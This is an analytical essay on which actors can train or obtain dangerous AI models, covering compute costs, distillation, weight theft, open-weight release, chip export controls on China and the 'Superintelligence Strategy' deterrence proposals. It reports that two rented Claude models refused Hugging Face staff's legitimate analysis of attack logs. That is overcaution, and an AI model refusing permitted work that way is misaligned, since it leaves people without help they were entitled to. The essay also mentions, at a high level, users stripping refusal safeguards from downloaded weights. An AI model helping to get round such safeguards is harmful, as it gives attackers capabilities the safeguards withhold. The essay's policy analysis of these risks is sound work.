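# Who can train a dangerous AI model: states, non-state actors and the limits of denial

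## The claim, and the ways to obtain a capable AI model

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text, code and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. Developers then train this base model further, in a stage called post-training, to give it new skills and habits, such as writing software or refusing dangerous requests. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model with a small fraction of the hardware used to train it.

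The most capable models at a given date make up the frontier. Some of their abilities are useful to attackers, above all finding flaws in software and advising on work with pathogens. If a model can help someone cause mass harm, who can be prevented from obtaining it? Governments have faced a similar question about uranium and the ingredients of nerve gas.

Some strategists answer that it depends on whether the someone is a state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, gave a prominent version of this answer. The argument has three steps:

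1. A state with talent and computing power can rebuild what others have built, so controls only delay it.
2. Non-state actors cannot train such models, so they depend on models that others lose or release.
3. Lasting denial should therefore aim at non-state actors, and against states one should expect only delay.

Denial means keeping a dangerous capability out of someone's hands, permanently or temporarily. A non-state actor is any person or organisation that is not a government. By this definition, the second step of the argument is false, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are non-state actors and train frontier models. Its defenders mean groups that must hide, such as terrorist cells, violent cults and criminal gangs. A company can openly order chips, advertise jobs and sign a contract with a power utility because its staff do not risk arrest. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not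 divide actors strictly by statehood, since their term "rogue actors" covers both terrorist groups and small pariah states.

### What training a frontier model takes

Training capacity is everything an actor needs to train a capable model itself: chips, money, skilled staff, data, time and freedom from interference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) groups the technical inputs into data, algorithms and compute (computing power), with people needed to make all three work together. It argues that compute is the easiest of these to withhold. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information that people can copy easily. A few firms also control key steps in making chips, and a large training site uses so much power that outsiders can detect it.

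The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 246 million hours on H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, equivalent to 100,000 chips running day and night for a little over three months. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $490 million. The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 31 wind turbines produce in a year. All of these numbers rest on vague public statements by xAI, so the true ones could differ a good deal. The scale is plausible, though, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of the same year, took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165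 days. That estimate drew partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, which suggests that a training run of this size would be hard to keep secret.

Not all newer frontier models have needed more compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. That much compute would cost around $100 million at Grok 4's price per operation. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement concerns most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest of them may have used more.

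The final run is also the smaller part of the expense. Before it, a developer runs small-scale experiments, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that under 10% of it went into the final runs of released models. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure of its method before it spends a large sum on one long run. Grok 4 may show that having enough chips does not make up for a weaker method. Transformer notes that it had more training data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some observers blame weaker algorithms.

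A follower may be able to skip some of this research by reading the leaders' publications, hiring people who have heard the rumours, studying the leaders' models, or learning that a thing is possible. If so, followers should spend less on exploration and a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu checked this against two Chinese developers that had disclosed their finances to go public. MiniMax fits the prediction, with about 23% of its research compute going into final runs, but Z.ai's share, about 12%, is close to OpenAI's. The test is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide. The total amounts spent are more informative. Over twelve months, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

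Staff are the other large cost. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs for up to 45 models. For the few where it covered all of development, researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49% of the cost, hardware 47 to 67% and energy 2 to 6%. Stealing electricity would therefore save a group very little, but a group that cannot recruit lacks staff who account for up to half the cost of development. It can rent chips by the hour under a false name, but it cannot get a few dozen experienced engineers that way.

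Staying at the frontier costs even more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost is rising 3.5-fold a year. The leading developers now build one-gigawatt data centres, which take about two years to complete. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the price of one at $38 billion up front, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that hardware serves paying customers, so these sums overstate the cost of training.

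A useful model can cost far less than a record-breaking one. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 is a good case because enough is public to do the arithmetic. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computing systems, records that Microsoft trained it on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. The model uses 35 billion of its weights at each step, and it read about 33.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. A standard rule of thumb counts six operations per active weight per token:

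6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (33.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a seventieth of Grok 4's compute, or some $7 million at Grok 4's price per operation. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, the model it made from this base, is competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. The $7 million excludes post-training, failed experiments and salaries, and Microsoft is a very different organisation from a terrorist cell. Still, the entry price for a capable model is far below half a billion dollars, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. The American think tank RAND has put this trend into an economic model.

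### Five ways to obtain a model

Training a model from scratch requires all of the above. It also gives outsiders the most chances to intervene, since chip makers, cloud companies, banks, utilities and intelligence services may each notice a large training run and can refuse to serve it or try to stop it.

Distillation is cheaper. The follower puts a great many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It needs a base model, modest compute, and access to the stronger model for long enough to collect the answers. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recounts an early example from March 2023, when Stanford researchers spent under $600 to turn Meta's LLaMA model into a chatbot called Alpaca by training it on text from an OpenAI model. Companies now do this on an industrial scale. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's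 disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. The owner of the stronger model can counter distillation by limiting how much each customer may ask and closing suspicious accounts. Distillation also tends to transfer only the skills that the questions touch, so a follower will not gain expertise from a stronger model that refuses to provide it.

A group that steals a model doesn't have to train one. It needs a way into the developer's network, or an employee willing to copy a file, and then enough chips to run the model. Theft takes the skills of a spy or a burglar, so the group doesn't need anyone who understands machine learning. The only barrier to theft is the developer's security, along with any help its government gives. A group can also use a model that someone else stole. If stolen weights are posted on the internet, anyone can download them, and CFG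 stresses that this is irreversible because nobody can find and delete every copy.

The easiest way to get a full copy of an AI model is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to take. The user needs an internet connection and hardware to run the model. The largest models need a server with several data-centre chips, which can be rented by the hour. Post-training usually teaches such a model to refuse harmful requests, but CFG points out that researchers have bypassed these safeguards, including LLaMA's, and a user with their own copy can keep altering it without interference. Only the developer can prevent this, and only before releasing the weights.

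Finally, renting means using a model that stays on its owner's computers. The customer needs an account and a means of payment. The owner sees every request, can refuse it, and can cut the customer off. Refusals also affect honest users. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, wanted to analyse the logs of an attack on their systems. The Memo, a newsletter, reports that two rented Claude models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, and that the staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. An attacker whom Claude refused could make the same switch in an afternoon.

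The second step of the argument, that non-state actors depend on what others "lose or release", covers theft and downloading. It omits renting, where a customer who gets past the filters gets the help he wanted from a model its owner has neither lost nor released. It also omits combinations of methods, since a group that could never train a base model may well be able to download one and post-train it for its own purposes, at a cost closer to Alpaca's than to Grok 4's.

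### Frontier capability and fixed capability

"Keeping AI from someone" can mean keeping them from the frontier, which advances over time, or from a fixed capability, meaning a particular level of ability such as expert help with hacking.

The follower's model can do now what the leading models could do L years ago, where L is the follower's lag. If the leading models gained a dangerous ability in year T, the follower's model gains it in year T + L. With a constant lag, the follower never catches up, but it still gains every ability the leading models have had, L years late. Keeping the dangerous ability from the follower permanently would require its lag to grow by about a year every year.

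A model can trail the best ones and still be dangerous, as hacking shows. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it six to seven months behind closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

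A delay of several months can help the people who maintain Firefox. If they get the better model first and use that time to find and fix flaws in the browser, anyone who obtains a similar model later will have fewer flaws to attack. The value of a delay depends on the harm. Software makers can ship a fix in days, but a new vaccine takes far longer to test and distribute, so six months provides much less protection against a pathogen. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance also falls during the delay. Epoch AI finds declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

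### What would count against each step

The claim about states covers only those "with talent and computing power", and chip controls work by restricting computing power. A well-supplied state that catches up is therefore weak evidence for the claim. A better test is a state that has the talent but that others are trying to deny chips. If its lag holds steady or shrinks, controls are only delaying it, as the argument predicts. If the lag grows by a year each year, controls are denying it the capability, and the first step of the argument is wrong. That could happen if the leaders' own models speed up their research so much that their lead keeps growing. Sabotage could have the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can sabotage one another's AI projects with relative ease, and a state whose data centres keep breaking down will not rebuild a capable model, however good its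 engineers are.

A single hidden group that trained a dangerous model from scratch would refute the claim that such groups cannot. The main weaker evidence against the claim would be a fall in the full cost of some dangerous capability, including staff and failed experiments, to what a rich sect or a drug cartel could afford. A $7 million base run suggests that chip prices will stop being a barrier before the shortage of skilled people does. Specialised models also weaken the claim, since Sastry and colleagues warn that a narrow model can be dangerous with very little compute, too little for chip controls to catch. The claim would gain support if well-funded groups tried to build such a capability and failed because they lacked staff or had to work in secret.

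Besides the two claims before it, the conclusion that lasting denial should aim at non-state actors requires every developer with a dangerous capability to keep it from others indefinitely. A single release or leak is enough to end denial for everybody. If states can rebuild whatever others have built, this requirement becomes harder to meet, because the number of holders grows and each new one decides for itself whether to publish. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The conclusion would look sound if several developers held some dangerous capability for years and no open-weight model matched it. For hacking, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, so denial to non-state actors has so far also been only a short delay.

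## The 2025 "Superintelligence Strategy": security against terrorists but not against superpowers

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Most of the paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and how the United States and China might avoid a war over it. One chapter covers nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for stopping the spread of dangerous technology. The paper's strategy relies on threats against rival powers, which leave them able to act but unwilling, and on denial against terrorists.

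### Why deter some actors and deny others

Deterrence discourages an action by threatening consequences, so it works only on an opponent who has something to lose and cares about losing it. Hendrycks gave the example of power grids in a podcast interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). China could take down an American grid fairly easily, but it holds back because the United States would probably do the same in return. A terrorist cell has no grid, often has no known address, and may have members who expect to die in the attack.

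The paper's main proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is a threat to act before an attack, whereas retaliation of this kind comes after one. If a state seemed about to let AI systems design their own successors without human direction, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the result. They would spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, attack its cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. A state that expects this response has less reason to start such a project.

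MAIM does nothing about a state that trains an ordinary model with expert knowledge of viruses. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such knowledge would probably not lead superpowers to sabotage each other, because they are much less interested in biological weapons than rogue actors are. A state with such a model is restrained by its own prudence and fear of retaliation.

*Refining MAIM*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. It concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that vague lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, without specifying how destructive, and no rival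 has tested that threshold.

Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-enabled attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt a state to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM does not require identifying an attacker, since it targets a visible AI project, but that does not help against an anonymous attack on a water system. Deterrence is therefore a fairly good reason to worry less about states using pathogens, but a weaker reason to worry less about them hacking.

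### Who counts as a rogue actor

In the interview, Hendrycks explained that "rogue actors", the term that puts small pariah states alongside terrorist groups, is shorthand for actors who are imprudent, irrational or unconcerned with their own survival. The test is therefore whether threats would restrain an actor, and being a government does not settle it. Applied to four kinds of actor, the strategy comes out like this:

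| Actor | A government? | Would threats restrain it? | What the strategy prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States or China | Yes | Yes | Deter it, and accept that it has capable models |
| Small pariah state | Yes | Not reliably | Deny it chips and weights |
| Terrorist group | No | No | Deny it chips, weights and unfiltered access |
| AI company | No | Yes, through courts and regulators | Test its safeguards and hold it liable for misuse |

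This is more defensible than a line between states and everyone else, but harder to apply. The ruler of a pariah state usually wants to stay alive and in power, so threats may work better on him than on a cult that wants the world to end. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave weapons-capable models with "responsible states" but give no rule for deciding which states are responsible.

A prudent state could also arm a less cautious group. Frazier asked whether China might let militants in the Middle East have advanced AI in order to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this unlikely for AI that could help make biological weapons, because the weapon could evolve. More generally, he said, a model's dangerous abilities are so entangled that a state would struggle to hand over some without the others. This gives states a reason for caution, but they have long armed proxies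 they could not fully control, and they might consider a hacking model an acceptable risk.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

The paper proposes three layers of denial, which correspond roughly to the ways of obtaining a model. Tracking chips hinders training, securing weights hinders theft and downloading, and safeguards on models in use hinder renting.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control advanced AI chips as they control enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips are still there, tamper-evident cameras would record between visits, and owners would have to prove that they had destroyed any chips they declared obsolete. A chip can also estimate its own location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points. The estimate is accurate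 to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell one country from another in most cases. The chip's software could disable it in a forbidden country, require regular renewal of a digital permit, or refuse to link it with unapproved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes controlling chips because computing power predicts a model's ability. Across the models it plots, training compute and overall test performance have a correlation of more than 95%. It infers from this that controls on compute "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors".

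Securing a model's weights means protecting a file from hackers and from the developer's own staff, who might copy it for money, under pressure from a foreign government, or because they believe everyone should have it. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends giving access only to those who need it, letting companies vet job applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows, and having intelligence agencies warn companies about hackers' methods. It also suggests that a company could deter thieves from using its weights by announcing that it has hidden backdoors in them, whether or not it has.

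Safeguards matter when the model stays on its owner's computers. Developers filter its inputs and outputs, train it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and install "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity indicates work on weapons. Some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes checking customers' identities. A new anonymous account would face every filter, while a virologist with a verified need could have some of them removed. Government testers would try to break the safeguards, and a developer whose model helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction would be presumed partly liable.

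Each layer has gaps, and "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on the other layers to cover them. But once an attacker has a model's weights, even good safeguards are of little use because he can remove them. Chip controls may still slow him down, depending on how much hardware the model needs.

### Why public release could be worse than theft by a rival

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends security good enough to stop well-funded terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders, but calls security against the most capable states "implausible". Closing every route for espionage could take years of intense effort, which the paper argues would damage the country making it. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. A company that dismissed both groups would lose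 much of its talent to competitors abroad, and would then have to move the remaining staff to an isolated site. Rivals might take the move as preparation for a bid to dominate them.

Anthropic drew a similar line in the security policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its standard was meant to stop most attackers, including terrorist organisations, organised criminals, the company's own employees and state programmes that attack broadly without choosing a target. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft later.

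Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower. Any terrorist group can get a published model, nobody can take it back, and terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. Theft by a rival gives the model to one more government, which was probably going to build something similar anyway.

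"Superintelligence Strategy" therefore proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. The precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which great powers joined although they distrusted one another. It is uncertain whether the United States and China would agree to such a ban. The paper focuses on virology because a pathogen copies itself, so a small release can grow into a pandemic, and because defenders need far longer to develop a cure than an attacker needs to spread the disease. It does not oppose open-weight models in general, and acknowledges that they have clear benefits, including for safety research. But it argues that testing a model before release cannot establish whether it is safe to release, since users can later train it on virology papers or find ways to draw out more of its capabilities.

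The ban would already have mattered when it was proposed. "Superintelligence Strategy" reports that some leading models without biological safeguards were then beating experts on numerous virology tests. Good test results do not show that a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work, so a treaty would have to define "expert-level" carefully. The paper's conclusion extends the restriction to open-weight models with advanced hacking abilities. That is probably too late, because the open-weight GLM-5.3 would be hard to exclude from any definition of such abilities after its attacks on Firefox.

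### The nuclear comparison

Much of the chapter's appeal comes from a comparison with nuclear weapons. Making weapons-grade uranium takes a large industrial plant. A determined state can build one, but a terrorist group cannot build or hide one, so it has to steal or buy uranium that a state has made. Guarding the material therefore stops terrorists but only slows states. Rival great powers have cooperated on this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian stocks of uranium and chemical weapons, because loose material threatened everybody.

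Chips play the role in AI that uranium plays in nuclear weapons. Model weights fit this comparison badly because a thief can copy them and share them with the whole world, which is impossible with stolen uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues compare leaked information of this kind to a bioweapon "cookbook", which is more accurate and less reassuring.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, objects that AI keeps needing less of its "uranium", computing power, to reach a given capability. She asks the reader to imagine that engineers kept finding ways to build a bomb from less uranium at lower enrichment. At first, governments could watch a few mines and plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective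 every year. She thinks AI is similar, because something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

The history of nuclear policy shows how unusual this would be. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara expected in the 1960s that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others could follow as the cost fell "by a factor of two to five times". That prospect helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union together to limit the spread. The cost of running an AI model at a fixed level of performance has been falling by more than McNamara's factor every year.

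Toner's argument also points to a flaw in the inference from the 95% correlation. The correlation means that models trained with more compute tend to be better, but the compute needed for a particular ability can still fall over time. If better methods let developers reach every level of ability with a tenth of the compute, the correlation among the new models could be just as strong, and a group with few chips would still be much closer to a dangerous model.

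Her gaming-chip example, however, is about running a model that someone has already trained. A group that cannot train a model benefits from cheaper hardware only if it can get the weights. Keeping weights private would therefore still help after chip controls had stopped working, though as training costs fall, more developers must do so.

In a related objection published by Columbia University's Knight Institute in May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They say AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and capable adversaries can match the most advanced models within months. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit what researchers may publish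 or where they may work. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

Chips are physical, and a few companies control their production. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn accept that chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. But they point out that a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the product any other way. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies are learning to make their own, and better algorithms can substitute for some of the hardware.

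Even after a model is released, the hardware needed to run it remains a barrier. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips. At the $30,000 or more per chip that Hendrycks mentioned, 64 chips would cost about $2 million. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour, the price used above for Grok 4, would cost about $130 an hour, though newer chips cost more. A terrorist group with a few thousand dollars could probably afford to rent them, but it would have to go through a cloud company, which could check who its customers are. Smaller models require neither that much hardware nor a cloud company.

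Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of knowing which activities to look for, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). But an AI model that helps design a vaccine may use the same knowledge to help design a pathogen. The model's owner can check customers' identities to try to separate good uses from bad ones, but only while it controls access to the model.

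Hendrycks and Khoja have since written that their case rests on the particular features of AI and uses the nuclear parallel only for teaching. But they were defending MAIM, and the chapter on terrorists relies much more on the parallel. "Superintelligence Strategy" itself contains a better reply to Toner, who reads it as a plan to deny dangerous models to terrorists indefinitely. It says nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and proposes using the time gained to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner would also use a delay to prepare defences. The remaining disagreement is over how much surveillance a delay is worth, and the paper does not estimate how long the delay would last.

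Toner's view of chip controls is nearly the opposite of the paper's. She thinks they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement, but can realistically limit how many actors assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips used at the frontier. She also thinks chips that report their location are a promising way to verify agreements between the United States and China. If she is right, tracking chips works better against states and large companies than against the terrorists Hendrycks and colleagues designed it to stop.

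### The case for protecting weights from states too

The ranking of dangers in *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a reason to stop states from stealing models. If public release is the worst outcome, it matters how well a state protects a model it has stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. A state could also lose the weights to a hacker or a disloyal employee, so each state that steals a model adds another place from which terrorists might get it.

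A stolen model may also help the thief build more models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. A main use case in its *Threat Model* chapter is a lab that has nearly automated AI research. A state that stole such a lab's model could use it to build the next one, and so turn a single theft into a lasting programme.

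Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, thinks such protection is feasible if companies concentrate on weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he agrees that clearances for everyone are not viable, and that ideas are too hard to protect because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence. Weights are easier to protect because they form a file of several terabytes, and almost all employees can do their work by sending questions to the model without ever touching that file. A data centre could limit how much data leaves, allow only traffic of an approved form, and require several people to authorise any transfer of the weights. Companies already protect the internet's most valuable cryptographic keys in a similar way, while billions of people rely on those keys every day.

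This largely answers the objection about foreign staff. A company would have to dismiss researchers to protect what they know, but Brundage's design protects a file that most of them do not need to handle. The design would still be inconvenient and expensive. Sella Nevo, in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that full-scale facilities of this kind would cost tens of billions of dollars. He recommends developing the tools now and deciding later where to use them, because a government that waits until it needs them will be years too late. Competition would discourage any one company from paying for them on its own.

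The remaining objection is that secrecy would be dangerous. MAIM depends on each side being able to see and damage the other's projects. In the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to limit defences against missiles because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

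The objection applies more strongly to a buried, sealed laboratory than to secured model weights. A rival unable to copy the weights could still damage the cooling system or disable the power plant, and Hendrycks told Frazier that the latter would be enough. Securing the weights might, however, make it harder to corrupt a training run covertly, leaving the rival with more open and provocative attacks. But some agreements between rivals would need very secure weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model in a few known data centres so that inspectors can monitor its use, which works only if no copies leave those centres. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier version of that report in support of verification.

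Both sides agree that security against superpowers would take years, but they disagree about whether to start. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so even if the work stays on schedule, the security may not be ready before the models that most need it are.

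## China: what chip controls delay and what they do not stop

China is the best available test of the claim that controls only delay a capable state. It has skilled engineers, rich technology companies and plenty of electricity, and since 2022 the United States has tried to deny it advanced chips.

### Four years of changing controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls a year later, and in December 2024 BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

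Chip policy then changed direction several times. In July 2025 the Trump administration lifted a block on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track the H20 or switch it off remotely. In January 2026 BIS began to allow case-by-case sales of the H200, which the Institute for Progress places one generation behind the best chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

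Throughout this period, Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they could not buy, including chips in other countries. Large data centres in Malaysia became a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

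"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A customer who stays under that limit can still train a useful model. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip worked as fast as those that trained Grok 4, 760 H100s could do that much computation in under four months. BIS also counts several data centres as one only if they are linked, so a customer might rent less than the limit at each of several separate sites. The rule restricts training at the frontier much more than training a year or two behind it.

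### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Grok 4's training run used about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, twelve times as many as xAI used for that run. The number of chips may be smaller because newer chips draw more power, but newer chips also do more work per watt.

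*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the estimate with customs statistics. China records the country where a product was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships the product to. If a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia on its way to China, Chinese customs list it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwanese customs list it as an export to Malaysia. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

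Ordinary servers are legal to sell to China, so this mismatch alone proves little. The prices are better evidence, because servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, the price of a server full of AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 and eight chips per server, that would be 220,000 chips, less than a fifth of the estimated 1.2 million. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders cannot check.

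Enforcement has been slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Treasury secretary was still criticising the department for its delay in restricting sales to the company. Chips sold under licence can also be diverted. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that a buyer inside China can pass chips on after import and that shell companies can hide who receives them.

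Chinese factories have not yet made up for the missing imports. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that China is behind in producing AI chips and doubts that China can expand production fast enough to narrow the computing gap much within two or three years. One reason is that the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are made by a single company, in the Netherlands. Helen Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast that controls on such equipment are better justified than controls on chips, because China cannot buy a substitute elsewhere. She thinks the US government has neglected the equipment controls and granted too many licences while it argued about chips.

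### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American developers made every frontier model in that period.

The measure relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each test it estimates a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply results on that test rise with ability. It also estimates an ability, C, for each model. The model's expected result on the test is then:

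expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The index uses the values of C, D and s that best fit all known results, so it can compare two models that have not taken all the same tests. The lag is the time between the dates when each country's models reached the same score.

The newest estimate by this method is lower than the average. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), uses early test results to place it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. A trend line through earlier releases gives about six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had estimated that an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind,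 according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Other measures make the gap look much smaller. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 finds that Kimi K3 lags by only 1.2 to 1.6 months, but coding and agent tasks make up 58% of that index, and Chinese developers may be concentrating on those skills. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by just 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). A percentage lead cannot be read as a length of time, because near the top of a test, where further progress is hard, a few points can represent months of work.

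All these figures also depend on release dates, and American companies have begun to hold back their strongest models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Kimi K3 did not come close to Mythos Preview's estimated score. scaling01 projects that Chinese developers will match that score between December 2026 and March 2027, about nine to 11 months after the announcement. If the leading companies are speeding up, followers will need longer than their present lag to match today's best model.

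### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

The lag is small compared with the difference in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. Both are much smaller than Chinese companies such as Alibaba, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese companies may be narrower.

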